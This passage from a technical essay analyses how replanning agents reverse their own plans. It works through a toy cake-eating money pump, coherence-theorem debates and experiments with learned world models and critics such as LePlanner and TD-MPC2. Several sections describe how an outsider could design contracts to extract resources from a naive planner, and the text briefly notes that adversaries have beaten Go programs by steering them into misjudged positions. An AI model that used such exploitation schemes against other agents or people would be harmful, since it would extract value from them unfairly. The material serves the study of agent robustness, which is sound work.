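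The cake-eater has a similar weakness. If it has no terminal value but predicts that it will save some cake at the second step, it regards that saving as a mistake. Before its first bite, it would give up as much as 0.200 of the cake for a contract that nobody can undo. It would then eat everything in two steps and collect only 1.20 over its life. Without a good terminal value, foresight only changes what the outsider can sell. Hammond found a more general limit in 1976, according to the abstract on the University of Warwick's *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism* page. Under special assumptions, naive and sophisticated choices fit a preference ordering only if they coincide.

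The philosopher Edward McClennen defended another reply, resolute choice, in which an agent carries out the plan it adopted even if it would not choose that plan afresh. Gustafsson rejects six versions of this. If the agent acts against its present preference, it ignores a preference that already reflects everything it cares about. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it concedes that the original ones were the problem. If it makes itself unable to deviate, it uses an option that the original decision problem did not include. If it values keeping to plans for its own sake, it gives weight to a sunk cost.

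Some of these objections matter less for a machine. An engineer can make a planner unable to deviate by raising its execution stride, and won't care whether philosophers count that as a different decision problem. Resolve has a practical drawback for the cake-eater, because a resolute cake-eater would refuse to pay for release, eat all its cake in two steps and collect 1.35, exactly what the outsider's repeated scheme would have left it with.

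Refusing to sign anything works much better here, because the cake-eater then gives up only one crumb per step and keeps its 1.87. But a blanket refusal would also rule out useful contracts, and a planner that bids in an electricity market has to make binding commitments to take part.

### From a possible pump to a working one

An outsider needs to know the planner's horizon, or at least enough about its objective to predict when it will change course and how much it will value release from the contract. If the outsider asks for 0.25 of the cake in exchange for release, the cake-eater honours the contract and the outsider loses a crumb. Haggling could replace some of this knowledge. The scheme can still satisfy Gustafsson's rule that the exploiter may not know more than the agent, because the outsider can announce both offers in advance. The planner then has all the information it needs to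 predict its reversal, but does not use it.

The planner's model must also represent the trade. TD-MPC's world model predicts how motor commands will change a latent state, so the planner cannot accept an offer unless someone adds an action for signing and a state for being under contract. A door that locks behind a robot might serve as a contract, but the outsider would profit only if the robot could open it by giving up something the outsider wants, such as battery charge or delivery time. Game-playing programs are more vulnerable because their models already include the opponent's moves. Researchers have beaten strong Go programs by steering them into positions they misjudge.

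Small gains add up only if the outsider can repeat the trade. *Money pumping* distinguishes schemes that return the victim to the same position, and so can run again at once, from those that yield one gain per set-up. The cake scheme can run at every step, but the cake is smaller each time. Repetition also gives the victim a chance to learn. The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* argues that the standard pump works only on an agent that treats each choice as its last. A critic trained on what happened after each signature could learn to give signed contracts a low value, even if the planner never predicted its own replanning. Whether it would learn this before the planner lost much depends on how often the critic trains and how noisy its rewards are.

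Whether a planner is exploitable therefore depends on who is trying to exploit it. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, one speaker says that a system from which you can't extract resources acts like an agent, and the other adds "with respect to you". A planner might be safe from everyone who lacks its source code but easy to exploit for a competitor who has it. A planner can also suffer losses that nobody gains from, as the warehouse robot does when it loses 14 by driving laps.

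### When competition protects naive agents

Economists have studied the same scheme with consumers as the victims. In *Safety in Markets*, Laibson and Yariv (2007) model a competitive economy in which people may have time-inconsistent preferences and any beliefs about their own future behaviour. They show that competition eliminates the profits from exploiting such people, although a monopolist could exploit them.

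In the cake example, competition would work mainly through the payment for signing. Once the cake-eater has signed, only the holder of the contract can release it, so the holder is a monopolist. But rivals who expected to sell a release for 0.200 would outbid one another for the signature until most of that gain went to the cake-eater in advance. In an earlier version of the paper, Yariv and Laibson (2004) add that when trading is costly, sure-loss schemes are plausible only against people with wrong beliefs about their own future behaviour. Naive planners have such beliefs.

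Competition can remove the exploiter's profit without removing the harm. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, study competing lenders whose borrowers have a taste for immediate gratification. The predicted contracts resemble many credit cards and subprime mortgages, with cheap terms for quick repayment and large penalties for delay. Most borrowers who underestimate their own impatience sign up expecting to repay quickly. They then borrow too much, put off repaying, pay the penalties and suffer large welfare losses. As evidence that real borrowers misjudge themselves, Heidhues and Kőszegi cite Skiba and Tobacman's work on payday loans. Most of those borrowers defaulted, but only after paying heavily to keep the loan going. In calibrated models, only people who are partly naive about their own time inconsistency behave this way.

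The cheap terms attract these borrowers, who end up not using them, and the same trick works on the cake-eater. The planner with the 90% critic would give up only 0.00006 of cake to escape a contract for its own plan. After its first bite, it has 0.783 of a cake left, and the outsider offers to swap this for 3.49 cakes at the second step, which it must eat at once, with nothing afterwards. The planner rates this offer at 1.867, the same as its own plan, so adding a crumb is enough to make it sign. At the second step, it looks one step further before relying on the critic and now values leftovers about 2% more. It rates its old cake, eaten however it chooses, at 1.899, against 1.867 for the contract, so it will give up as much as 0.026 of cake to get out.

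That price is about 400 times what the planner would pay to escape its own plan. With the half-value critic, the same kind of contract raises the price from 0.008 to 0.142. The price now falls only in proportion to the critic's error, because the promised consumption is far from the amount the planner prefers, and the planner's objective is nearly flat only around that amount. The outsider must credibly promise several cakes, although it never has to deliver them. So a small critic error guarantees small losses only if the outsider cannot design the contract.

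### Does a hard-wired cost function settle the matter?

People who worry about advanced AI often cite money pumps as a reason to expect that capable systems will act as if they maximised expected utility. This debate might seem irrelevant to LeCun's proposed agent, whose intrinsic cost is immutable. Its cost module outputs numbers, which can't form a cycle the way the job candidate's preferences do. The planner adds those numbers to a critic's estimate to get a complete ranking of its plans. By fixing the cost function, the designer has already decided what the agent cares about, so a coherence argument seems to have nothing left to establish.

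This is true of any single planning cycle but not of a sequence of them. The cake-eater's reward function never changes, and its ranking is complete and free of cycles at both the first and second steps, but it loses 27% of its cake because the two rankings differ. An outsider trades on the planner's choices, which depend on the horizon, the critic and the search as well as the reward function. Hammond's theorem is also about behaviour, and in a comment on Grilo's summary, Anthony DiGiovanni points out that such results leave open how an agent decides. A planner could therefore satisfy them without computing $V^*$, as long as it acted as if it had.

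A more basic objection is that no theorem proves that agents must be coherent. Thornley (2023) reviews the results usually cited in *There are no coherence theorems*. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, proves that an agent maximises expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms, but it is not about exploitation. The complete class theorem does cover strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes that the agent's preferences have no gaps. Money-pump arguments are meant to supply what these theorems lack, but Thornley objects that they rely on premises that may be false.

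Thornley's main example is an agent that can't rank a Fabergé egg against a long-lost wedding album, and still can't when somebody adds a dollar to the egg. Such an agent might swap the egg for the album and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. It can prevent this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. Thornley proves that, under some assumptions, this policy never makes the agent act against its preferences. Gustafsson would answer that once the original egg is out of reach, having given it up is a sunk cost. A commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* objected that, by the same standard, one could say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, since those have assumptions too. Thornley replied that he was using earlier writers' definition of "coherence theorem", and that no theorem meets it.

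This policy probably would not help the cake-eater. The cake-eater's scores are plain numbers, so it has no gaps between options. By the second step it has turned down the chance to keep all its remaining cake with no contract. It prefers that option to both honouring the contract and paying for release, so the policy forbids both. Thornley's proof avoids this situation by assuming that the agent predicts its own later choices, which a naive planner does not do. He adds that when an agent without such foresight loses money, the fault may lie in its reasoning rather than its preferences. An engineer could therefore look for the fault in the horizon and the critic rather than in the cost function.

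Even without a theorem, losses might push agents towards coherence. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) defends a claim of this kind against Rohin Shah's argument that coherence arguments don't show that advanced AI will be goal-directed. In a planner that learns, training would provide this push by improving the critic when reversals cause losses. But for contracts that copy the planner's own plan, the loss falls with the square of the critic's error, so the push fades well before the reversals stop. A cake-eater with a 90% critic still reverses its plan at every step, and an outsider who sold it a release each time would end up with 0.03% of the cake, a loss that noisy training data could easily hide.

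## Experiments on replanning with learned world models

Plan reversals are hard to observe directly, but researchers should be able to detect their effects by changing how often a planner replans. A planner that completes each plan before making another cannot reverse it partway. In some experiments, such a planner succeeded more often than one that replanned at every step with the same model and objective, which means frequent replanning did harm. In others it succeeded less often, which means the benefit of fresh observations outweighed any harm from reversals.

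### A controller that did better by replanning less

*LePlanner* reports the clearest case of harm. In its task, PushT, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped object into a target pose that it knows only from an image. A trial succeeds if the object ends within 20 pixels and 20 degrees of the target. Random actions succeed 2% of the time.

The researchers trained a controller network on top of an existing JEPA world model. The controller drafts a plan, uses the world model to predict where the plan leads, and revises it three times before acting. Each plan has five blocks of five actions. Originally, the researchers trained the controller to be at the goal when the fifth block ended. They then compared replanning after every block with carrying out all five blocks, both for the controller and for cross-entropy search with the same world model.

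| Planner | Replans after every block | Carries out all five blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Controller trained to arrive when the plan ends | 52% | 88% |
| Cross-entropy search | 34% | 90% |
| Controller trained to arrive at the goal's own time | 94% | 88% |

Each figure comes from the same 50 pairs of starting positions and goals, so each trial accounts for two percentage points. The researchers advise against drawing conclusions from differences below about eight points, but the gaps in the first two rows are 36 and 56 points.

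The test suits planners that carry out whole plans, because each goal is an image from 25 actions later in a recorded demonstration and plans are also 25 actions long. The deadline in the first plan is therefore about right. A planner that replans after the first block of five actions allows another 25 actions to reach the goal, though the demonstrator took only 20 more.

### Six other explanations

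The researchers first suspected a bug, because control theory usually favours frequent replanning. They ruled out six explanations before changing the objective. Two were technical: a fault in the measure of success, and wrongly scaled records of the controller's past actions. The other four are more informative about what was going wrong.

The gap appeared with all three random seeds, so it was not luck. Success rates were 52%, 64% and 42% with frequent replanning, and 88%, 90% and 86% with whole plans. Success with frequent replanning stayed at about 50% when the limit rose from 50 actions to 100 and then to 200, so the controller was not running out of time.

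The first block of the plans contained the largest actions. This counts against another explanation for the gap, that the plans left most of the movement to later blocks, which a planner that replans after every block never carries out. A separate test using the simulator's true states reproduced the gap, at 43% against 90%, which suggests that the world model's prediction errors were not the cause either.

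### Where the controller gets stuck

The remaining explanation was horizon-reset procrastination, in which each new plan postpones the deadline. To show why the objective allows this, the researchers compared two plans for a goal one block away. One approached the goal gradually over five blocks, and the other arrived in the first block and stayed there. Both ended at a distance of 0.0140 from the goal, so an objective that scores only the final distance gives them the same score.

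The original controller's training objective also included a term for distance from the goal along the way, which somewhat favoured early arrival. Removing this term reduced success with replanning after every block to 18%. Frequent replanning therefore did worse when the objective favoured early arrival less, as the procrastination account predicts.

They also measured how the distance to the goal changed from one replanning to the next, and fitted a straight line:

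$$D_{n+1} = c\,D_n + b, \qquad c = 0.579, \quad b = 0.041.$$

Each round leaves 58% of the old distance and adds 0.041. The distance stops changing when these two effects balance, at

$$D^* = \frac{b}{1-c} = \frac{0.041}{0.421} = 0.097.$$

The controller starts at a distance of 0.491 and can run ten blocks within the normal time limit. After ten blocks, only about $0.579^{10} \approx 0.004$ of the initial gap to 0.097 remains, which explains why extra time made no difference.

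In the earlier deadline example, $b$ is zero. That agent never arrives exactly, but given enough time it would get within any tolerance, including 20 pixels. Procrastination alone therefore can't explain why the PushT controller kept failing with four times as many actions. The explanation also requires the constant $b$, the distance that each round adds back. The researchers do not identify the source of $b$, but errors in the world model and imprecise pushes could both contribute.

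The fitted line describes an average run, and about half of the individual trials succeeded. The researchers infer from the low success rate that 0.097 is outside the success radius, but they did not measure how latent distance converts to pixels.

### Scoring arrival at the right time

The remedy changes only the training objective. Each training goal is an image from $q$ blocks later in a recording, where $q$ is between one and five. The new objective scores the predicted distance to the goal after block $q$ instead of after block five. It also adds half the average distance over the remaining blocks, to keep the controller at the goal once it arrives. The controller does not receive $q$ as an input, so it must infer from the images how long reaching the goal should take.

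For the goal one block away, the new objective gives the gradual plan a loss of 0.106 and the prompt plan a loss of 0.022. With this objective, the controller succeeded in 94% of trials when it replanned after every block and in 88% when it carried out whole plans. The fitted values of $c$ and $b$ fell to 0.392 and 0.024, which moved the stopping point from 0.097 to 0.039. Changing the weight on staying at the goal did not significantly affect success, so the researchers attribute the entire fix to the new arrival time.

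If the goal is five blocks away, the corrected controller should plan to arrive in five blocks, then in four, then in three as it replans. The planned arrival time stays the same, as it did in the deadline example for the agent that kept its original deadline.

The difference between 94% and 88% is only three trials, but a larger set of results suggests that the corrected controller benefits from frequent replanning. Across eleven random draws of 50 tasks, its success rate averaged 94.5% with frequent replanning and 87.5% with whole plans. With 550 trials for each, a gap of seven points is probably not chance. The headline success rate of 98% comes from a single draw, which the researchers selected because it had the best pair of results, 98% and 92%.

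The cause of the larger gap for cross-entropy search is less certain. The search scores plans by their final distance, so it may procrastinate for the same reason, but it also draws new random candidates each time it replans, which may make it switch plans. The researchers did not test it with a corrected arrival time.

On three other simulated tasks, frequent replanning did not clearly hurt the corrected controller. On two of them, the controller succeeded in every trial, whether it replanned often or executed whole plans. On the third, moving a cube with a robot arm, it scored 82% with frequent replanning and 92% with whole plans. This gap may be noise, because its score with whole plans on this task ranged from 76% to 92% across six draws.

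### Better estimates of the time remaining

The corrected controller still measures closeness by distance in the latent space. In *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, Singh (2026) replaced only that measure. The task was to reach a point in an arena of two rooms joined by a door. With the same type of world model, cross-entropy search reached 94% of goals 25 steps ahead in a recording, but only 26% of those 100 steps ahead.

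The latent distance between two positions stopped growing once they were about 80 units apart, and beyond about 120 units it shrank. The planner could therefore improve its score by moving away from a distant goal. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started. The world model's predictions were not the problem. Even 75 steps ahead, their error was 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moves, and the planner used predictions only 25 steps ahead.

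Singh trained a small network to estimate how many frames separate two images from the same recording. With this estimate as the terminal value, the planner reached 98% of goals at both distances. A simpler alternative computes the agent's position from the latent state with a linear formula, then measures the straight-line distance to the goal. With this alternative, the planner reached 88% of the distant goals. The network was worse at predicting straight-line distance, but its estimates took the wall into account. For pairs of points the same distance apart, the estimates were 24% higher when the points were in different rooms.

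The ranking reversed on a second world model, whose one-step prediction error was 0.410, compared with 0.116 for the first. Success on distant goals was 14% with latent distance, 34% with the learned time estimate and 70% with the linear formula. According to Singh, the network fails because it has to evaluate predicted states that don't resemble the real images it was trained on, while a linear formula works better on such states. On the second model, the network's average error rose from 10.4 frames for real states to 18.0 for predicted ones.

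This cannot be the whole explanation, because the 34% comes from a version of the network that Singh had also trained on predicted states. Its average error on those states was only 8.2 frames. But they were predicted from actions in the recordings, whereas the search tries thousands of other action sequences and keeps the ones that score best. A few badly overrated states could mislead the search even if the average error is small, as a single one did with the warehouse robot.

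Singh used one task and one training run per world model. Across four models, success on distant goals was higher when the model's latent distance ranked true distances better. The published figures don't support the paper's conclusion that success was also higher when predictions were less accurate. Three of the models have a measured prediction error, and their errors of 0.116, 0.410 and 0.829 corresponded to success rates of 26%, 14% and 80%.

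These results concern the quality of the terminal value, not plan reversals, because the planner always carried out its whole plan before making another. Even with a perfect estimate of the time remaining, the planner could have procrastinated if it had replanned more often. Suppose the goal is two steps away and the horizon is five. A plan that arrives after two steps and stays gets the same score as one that arrives after five, because both end at the goal, where the estimated time remaining is zero.

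Bellman's formula gives the two plans different totals, two and five, because it also adds a stage cost of one unit for each step before arrival. Without that stage cost, even the optimal value function does not guarantee consistent plans, because the planner's score no longer matches the objective for which that function is optimal. Adding the stage cost might have the same effect as the corrected arrival time in *LePlanner*, but neither study tried this.

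*Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* also tests latent distances trained to match a terminal value. The best version, which allows the distance from one state to another to differ from the distance back, succeeded in 71% and 96% of trials on two versions of a task with a wall, and in 63% on a maze. The best model trained only to predict succeeded in 55%, 89% and 54%, respectively. Each maze result comes from 80 trials, so the difference there could be due to chance.

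The researchers expect their distance estimates to be less accurate for faraway goals. Few training examples cover such goals, and discounting makes their values nearly equal. With a discount of 0.98, for example, a penalty of one per step adds up to 49.1 for a goal 200 steps away and 49.9 for one 300 steps away. A planner using these values would need a very accurate critic to determine which of two distant states is closer to the goal.

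### Planners that gain from frequent replanning

In another study, replanning less often lowered success. In *Planning as Descent*, Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2025) trained a planner for a simulated robot arm that moves a cube. The planner looks 80 steps ahead. It starts from random paths and adjusts them to lower a learned score, which is low for paths that are physically plausible and reach the goal at a chosen time.

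When the training data covered a wide range of clumsy behaviour, the success rate fell from 98% with replanning at every step to 90% with replanning every four steps. When the data consisted of narrow expert demonstrations, the same change reduced it from 95% to 64%, and replanning every 16 steps reduced it to 10%. The expert data contained no examples of recovering from mistakes, which Vélez García and colleagues think left the planner poorly prepared for the unfamiliar states it reached between replannings.

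This planner has no fixed deadline. Each time it replans, it tries 768 paths with different arrival times, keeps the five with the best scores, and picks one of those at random, with a mild preference for arriving sooner. It chose shorter arrival times as the arm approached the goal. Successive plans may well differ in detail because each starts from new random numbers. The planner still succeeded in 98% of trials, so changing plans often is not enough to cause failure.

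In *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2026) plan with ready-made policies instead of single actions. Each policy steers the robot towards a subgoal, and the world model predicts where the robot will be after following it for many steps. The planner chooses a sequence of policies, follows the first one for a while and then replans. It assumes that the robot will follow the last policy in the sequence indefinitely, so there is no deadline for replanning to reset. It also discounts later rewards, so arriving early improves the score.

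They tested five types of policy on seven groups of tasks and report that replanning at every step was about 20% better on average than replanning every five steps. The difference looks smaller in the average success rate over all 35 combinations, which was 69% when replanning at every step and 64% when replanning every five. In 13 combinations, replanning every five steps did better, usually by a little but twice by more than 15 points.

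One type of policy accounts for over three-quarters of the drop in average success. On the tasks with two, three and four cubes, its success fell from 50%, 73% and 39% to 19%, 33% and 0%. Frequent replanning probably helped mainly because the planner got to choose more of the actions, and revising plans may have had little to do with it. At each replanning, the planner picks the best next action itself and leaves later actions to the policy, which in this case behaves very randomly. When Farebrother and colleagues let the policy pick the first action as well in another test, success on the same three tasks fell to 13%, 5% and 0%.

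The policies also respond to new observations between replannings. Replanning every five steps therefore fixes only the subgoal for those steps, which is less risky than fixing all five actions in advance.

### Replanning only when needed

A planner can also keep its old plan until its predictions become too inaccurate. *AdaReP* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adds a rule of this kind to existing planners. The rule compares the states that the old plan predicted with the states that occur, and the planner makes a new plan if the difference exceeds a tolerance. The tolerance shrinks when recent differences have been large or when small actions have large effects. For example, a robot opening a door replans more often near the hinge, where a small movement turns the door a long way.

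On a real robot arm that opened doors and moved a T-shaped block, the planner succeeded in 36 of 50 trials with the rule and in 34 of 50 when it replanned at every step. The rule cut calls to the world model by more than 80%. With TD-MPC2 on 30 simulated tasks, it cut calls by 54.5% with about the same average score.

Cheng and colleagues wanted to save computation, but their experiment also indirectly tests the effect of reversals. Their rule prevents replanning when events have followed the plan closely, which is when a change of plan is most likely to be a reversal. Removing those changes should have raised the success rate if they did a lot of harm, or lowered it if they did a lot of good, but the results show neither. However, fifty trials are too few to detect a small effect, and an average over 30 tasks could hide gains on some and losses on others.

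In *Efficient Diffusion Planning with Temporal Diffusion*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present a planner that keeps its old plan and refines it as it acts. The planner uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a plan by removing the noise in many small steps. It removes all the noise from the next action but leaves progressively more in later ones. After each action, it observes the new state, removes a little more noise and extends the plan at the far end. It starts from scratch only if the plan differs too much from what actually happens.

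The planner makes decisions 11 to 24.8 times as fast as planners that replan from scratch at every step, with similar or better performance on a standard set of benchmarks. Guo and colleagues suggest that switching plans frequently can make actions discontinuous and keep an agent from reaching its goal, but they offer this as a motivation for their design. Their planner also has less to reverse, because it settles the details of later actions only shortly before carrying them out.

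### Why the results differ

The best-supported explanation for these differences is how much the objective favours early arrival. Frequent replanning did the most harm in *LePlanner*, where the original objective gave the controller little incentive to arrive before the end of its plan. It generally helped in *Planning as Descent* and with jumpy world models, where planners favour early arrival. These studies also differ in many other ways, including their robots, models and training data. But *LePlanner* also compares two controllers with the same world model, task and architecture, and changing the objective was enough to remove the harm.

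A moving deadline also matters more when the planner can reach the goal within its horizon, as it could from the start with the PushT goals. The planner then has time to spare and can delay its arrival. When the goal is farther away, the planner scores best by getting as close as it can, so a later deadline doesn't make it slow down.

The harm from replanning is also easier to detect when it is fairly safe to execute a whole plan without stopping to observe. In one PushT run, the world model's prediction error rose only from 0.009 to 0.074 over the five blocks, so the controller lost little by acting without new observations. The cube planner trained on expert data stood to lose much more, so if it had also had an incentive to delay, the benefit of new observations might have hidden the harm from replanning.

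None of these studies directly measures how much successive plans disagree. Cheng and colleagues track the difference between the actual and predicted states, which measures prediction error. The cake-eater's prediction error is zero even though it reverses its plans. The falling arrival times in *Planning as Descent* are closer to a direct measure, since they suggest that successive plans roughly agree on when to arrive, though not on how to get there.

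*LePlanner* treats similar success at both replanning frequencies as a sign of a "time-consistent" controller. This is weak evidence, because a planner can reverse its plans and still perform almost as well, as happened in the doubling system with a good terminal cost.

With a world model, a researcher could test for reversals directly by giving the planner the next state that its own model predicted, as if it were a real observation, and comparing the new plan with the rest of the old one. The planner would have learned nothing new, so any difference would be either a reversal or noise from a random search. Repeating the search from the same state would show how much of it was noise. The two PushT controllers don't search at random, so a single comparison from each state would show whether the corrected one keeps to its plans or reverses them harmlessly.

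## Experiments with critics trained alongside the planner

Most of the planners in the previous experiments used a scoring rule that was fixed before the test. In the TD-MPC family, the critic keeps learning from data the planner collects, so the planner's choices affect which of the critic's errors training can correct.

### The training loop

TD-MPC2 plans three steps ahead. In each of six rounds of search, it scores 512 action sequences, including 24 that the nominal policy proposes. It executes one action, then stores the action, the reward and the next state in a replay buffer that holds a million steps.

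Training draws short stretches from this memory. The critic $Q$ rates an action in a given state, and for each stored step it moves towards the target

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, \bar Q\big(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the nominal policy and $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic. The reward $r_t$ comes from an action that the planner chose, but the rest of the target assumes that the nominal policy acts next. TD-MPC2 actually trains five critics, and the target uses the lower of two picked at random, a common precaution against overestimation. The nominal policy trains to pick actions that the critics rate highly. When the planner next searches, the average of two critics supplies the terminal value, which completes the loop.

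An error can persist in this loop for a long time. In the small graph from Lin and colleagues, for example, a planner that starts on the left never visits the end state that its critic overrates. If the critic overrates an action, the nominal policy learns to choose it, but the planner often finds a better one, so the memory holds little evidence that would correct the estimate. Meanwhile, the targets keep using the inflated value.

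### How wrong the critics are

Lin and colleagues compared the critic's estimates at the start of an episode with the nominal policy's average discounted return over 100 episodes in which it acted alone.

| Task for TD-MPC2 | Numbers in each action | Critic's overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| One-legged hopper, standing | 4 | 15% |
| Dog, trotting | 36 | 231% |
| Humanoid, walking over slopes | 61 | 746% |
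| Humanoid, running | 61 | 2,159% |

On the running task, the error grew almost linearly across two million training steps when the planning horizon was one step. With the usual three-step horizon, the error grew faster at first but then slowed, and the robot eventually performed better.

It is hard to tell from these percentages how often the planner chose a bad plan. If the critic overrated every state by the same amount, the planner's ranking of plans would not change. Only errors that differ between states change the ranking, as they did when they kept the warehouse robot from docking.

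The overestimates are also measured against the return of the nominal policy, which can be far worse than the planner. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) lists scores for TD-MPC2 with and without its planner. The running humanoid scored 136 with the planner and 8 with the nominal policy alone, and on slopes the scores were 237 and 14, so the planner collected about 17 times as much on both tasks. The overestimate of 2,159% for running puts the critic at about 23 times the nominal policy's return, and the overestimate of 746% on slopes puts it at about 8 times. On slopes, the critic may therefore have predicted less than the planner would collect. This comparison is rough because the figures come from separate training runs and only the critic's estimates are discounted.

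Spieler and Behnke repeated the measurement on a simulated running dog and found a smaller error. TD-MPC2's critic overestimated returns early in training and underestimated them at the end. It also underestimated the returns of a stronger policy, which they took from BMPC, a variant that trains its policy to imitate the planner. Spieler and Behnke suggest that the cause may be more complex than systematic overestimation.

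The direction of the error matters for plan reversals because it determined which way the cake-eater departed from its plans. If a robot's critic switched from overestimating to underestimating values partway through training, the robot could likewise start reversing its plans in a different direction, but neither study tracked the robot's plans.

### Training the policy to copy the planner

Lin and colleagues' system, TD-M(PC)², addresses this problem by changing how the nominal policy learns. The replay buffer also stores the Gaussian distribution over actions that the planner's search ended with. Training still favors actions the critic rates highly, but now also favors actions that are likely under this distribution. The change takes fewer than ten lines of code and needs no extra computation. It stays off early in training because copying a planner that had not yet learned much sometimes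 left the robot stuck.

The critic's estimates moved closer to the measured returns on all four tasks. On a set of humanoid tasks with 61-dimensional actions, the average return after two million steps was more than double that of TD-MPC2. On seven simpler tasks, the average gain was slight and came mostly from three dog tasks.

In a test on two tasks, a policy that only copied the planner and ignored the critic did nearly as well, so most of the benefit seems to come from keeping the policy near actions the robot has tried. Copying also brings the critic closer to predicting what the planner will do, which should remove some reversals. It cannot remove all of them while the planner is suboptimal, because a critic that exactly predicted its own planner's returns would have to be optimal. The policy also copies a mixture of past planners, which may behave differently from the current one.

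### Penalising disagreement between critics

PL-MPC, the system in *Beyond Policy Alignment*, adds three changes to TD-M(PC)². The critic's targets include up to three rewards, instead of one, before they rely on the critic's own estimate. The policy copies actions from successful episodes more strongly. The third change lowers the terminal value wherever the five critics disagree:

$$\hat V = \bar Q_{\text{avg}} - \eta\,u,$$

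where $\bar Q_{\text{avg}}$ is the usual average of two critics, $u$ is the standard deviation of the five estimates, and $\eta$ rises towards 0.5 when the disagreement is unusually large.

The largest gains came on two humanoid tasks, balancing on an unstable board and running over hurdles. The researchers then removed each change in turn. The table gives average returns over three training runs, the standard deviation between runs, and success rates.

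| Version | Balancing | Success | Hurdles | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-M(PC)² | 98 ± 18 | 0% | 199 ± 13 | 0% |
| PL-MPC | 387 ± 255 | 19% | 466 ± 200 | 19% |
| Without the disagreement penalty | 206 ± 63 | 0% | 296 ± 21 | 0% |
| Without longer targets | 186 ± 51 | 0% | 530 ± 275 | 47% |
| Without weighted copying | 272 ± 221 | 15% | 231 ± 72 | 0% |

The penalty seems to help on both tasks, but the runs differ too much for a firm conclusion. On hurdles, the best of the three runs succeeded in 58% of episodes, but the average was 19%, so the other two almost never succeeded. The longer targets helped on one task and apparently hurt on the other. PL-MPC had a higher average than TD-M(PC)² on eight of the thirteen humanoid tasks and a lower one on the other five. It was much lower on running and on a difficult sitting task.

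The researchers also trained both systems in simulation to fit a wrench over a nut and tested them on a real arm. PL-MPC succeeded in 40 of 61 trials and TD-M(PC)² in 33 of 61. This difference could be due to chance, and the test used only one trained policy per system.

Spieler and Behnke give better evidence that disagreement between critics is a useful warning. In their tests of BMPC on the running dog, episodes with more disagreement had much lower returns (a rank correlation of −0.88) and usually larger critic errors (0.68). But penalising disagreement didn't reliably help. When they added a penalty to TD-MPC2 after training, its average score fell on all three sets of tasks.

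On the humanoid set, one task accounts for most of the fall. The score for reaching a point with the left hand dropped from 5,037 to 399, while the average over the other seven tasks fell only from 150 to 133. With BMPC, the same penalty raised the average over those seven tasks from 289 to 370 but again lowered the reaching score. The cause may be that the formula multiplies the disagreement by the average estimate, so doubling all rewards quadruples the penalty, and the reaching task has by far the largest rewards.

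A penalty can also cause new reversals. PL-MPC applies it only to the state where a plan ends. The planner might avoid a plan that ends in an uncertain state, then pass through that state after replanning, because it now lies inside the window, where the penalty doesn't apply. Spieler and Behnke's version also penalizes the steps inside the window, which makes this less likely.

Spieler and Behnke's planner, Dream-MPC, starts each search from a mixture of one-tenth old plan and nine-tenths nominal policy, then improves five candidates by following the gradient of the score. This takes 15 evaluations of the world model per action, compared with 9,216 for TD-MPC2. Reusing the old plan helped most when the planner also gathered the training data. Spieler and Behnke reuse the plan to save computation, and they did not test whether doing so makes successive plans agree.

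### Trucks and a chemical reactor

Hamze and colleagues compared planning with and without a learned terminal value, using a simulated truck on a three-lane highway where the other vehicles react to it. The planner chooses the truck's acceleration and lane every 0.2 seconds. The researchers trained the critic before the test and then kept it fixed. It estimates the optimal cost rather than the cost of a nominal policy, to avoid biasing the planner towards that policy's behaviour.

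The table gives the average cost per step over 100 drives with noisy measurements.

| Horizon | No terminal cost | Learned terminal cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 234,519 (86% of drives ended in a collision) | 1,475 |
| 2 steps | 1,769 | 585 |
| 3 steps | 830 | 329 |
| 4 steps | 1,259 | 979 |
| 5 steps | 754 | 1,872 (1% ended in a collision) |

With one step of planning, the truck without a critic kept its speed until it was too close to the vehicle ahead. Adding the critic prevented this entirely. The critic's advantage at longer horizons is less certain because a few dangerous moments account for most of the cost. At three steps, the difference is about twice its standard error, and the differences at four and five steps could easily be due to chance. With perfect measurements, the three-step planner had a higher cost with the critic (1,015) than without it (647).

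Hamze and colleagues also claim that the critic improves "decision consistency", but they never compare one plan with the next. The closest evidence is a penalty for changing lanes again shortly after the last change. With a three-step horizon, this penalty averaged 0.0112 per step with the critic and 0.0030 without it. If the penalty applies once per manoeuvre, the truck made about one quick second change every two drives with the critic and one every seven without it. The truck with the critic made more of these changes at every horizon. Some may have been sensible responses to traffic, so they do not prove that the critic caused reversals, but they are evidence against the claim that it made decisions more consistent.

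In the second study, *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning-Augmented Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Postdecision State-Value Functions*, Li and Lee (2026) simulated a controller for a chemical reactor in which the desired product can react further and become waste. The controller keeps the product's concentration at a target despite random disturbances. The critic is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty along with each estimate. The terminal cost is the estimate plus three standard deviations, so the controller avoids states where the critic's estimates are highly uncertain.

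The critic was trained in rounds. Each round consisted of running the current controller, fitting the critic to the costs that followed, and keeping the new controller only if it tracked the target at least as well as the best one so far. After five to eight successful rounds, the sum of squared tracking errors was 77% to 86% lower than for the same controller with no terminal cost, across five random seeds. The test used the same disturbances as training, so the gain might be smaller with new disturbances.

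Li and Lee also tried the critic without the uncertainty term and with the term's sign reversed. The performance of both variants rose and fell between rounds, whereas the cautious version improved steadily. The comparison isn't fair, because they screened out worse controllers only for the cautious version. In one of the five seeds, the version without the term reached a lower error than the cautious version ever did.

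In these experiments, "policy chattering" refers to controllers that fluctuate between training rounds, which is different from a controller changing its plans while it runs. The score also counts only tracking error, so a controller could reverse its plan at every step and still score well as long as the concentration stayed near the target.

### Attacks on a superhuman Go program

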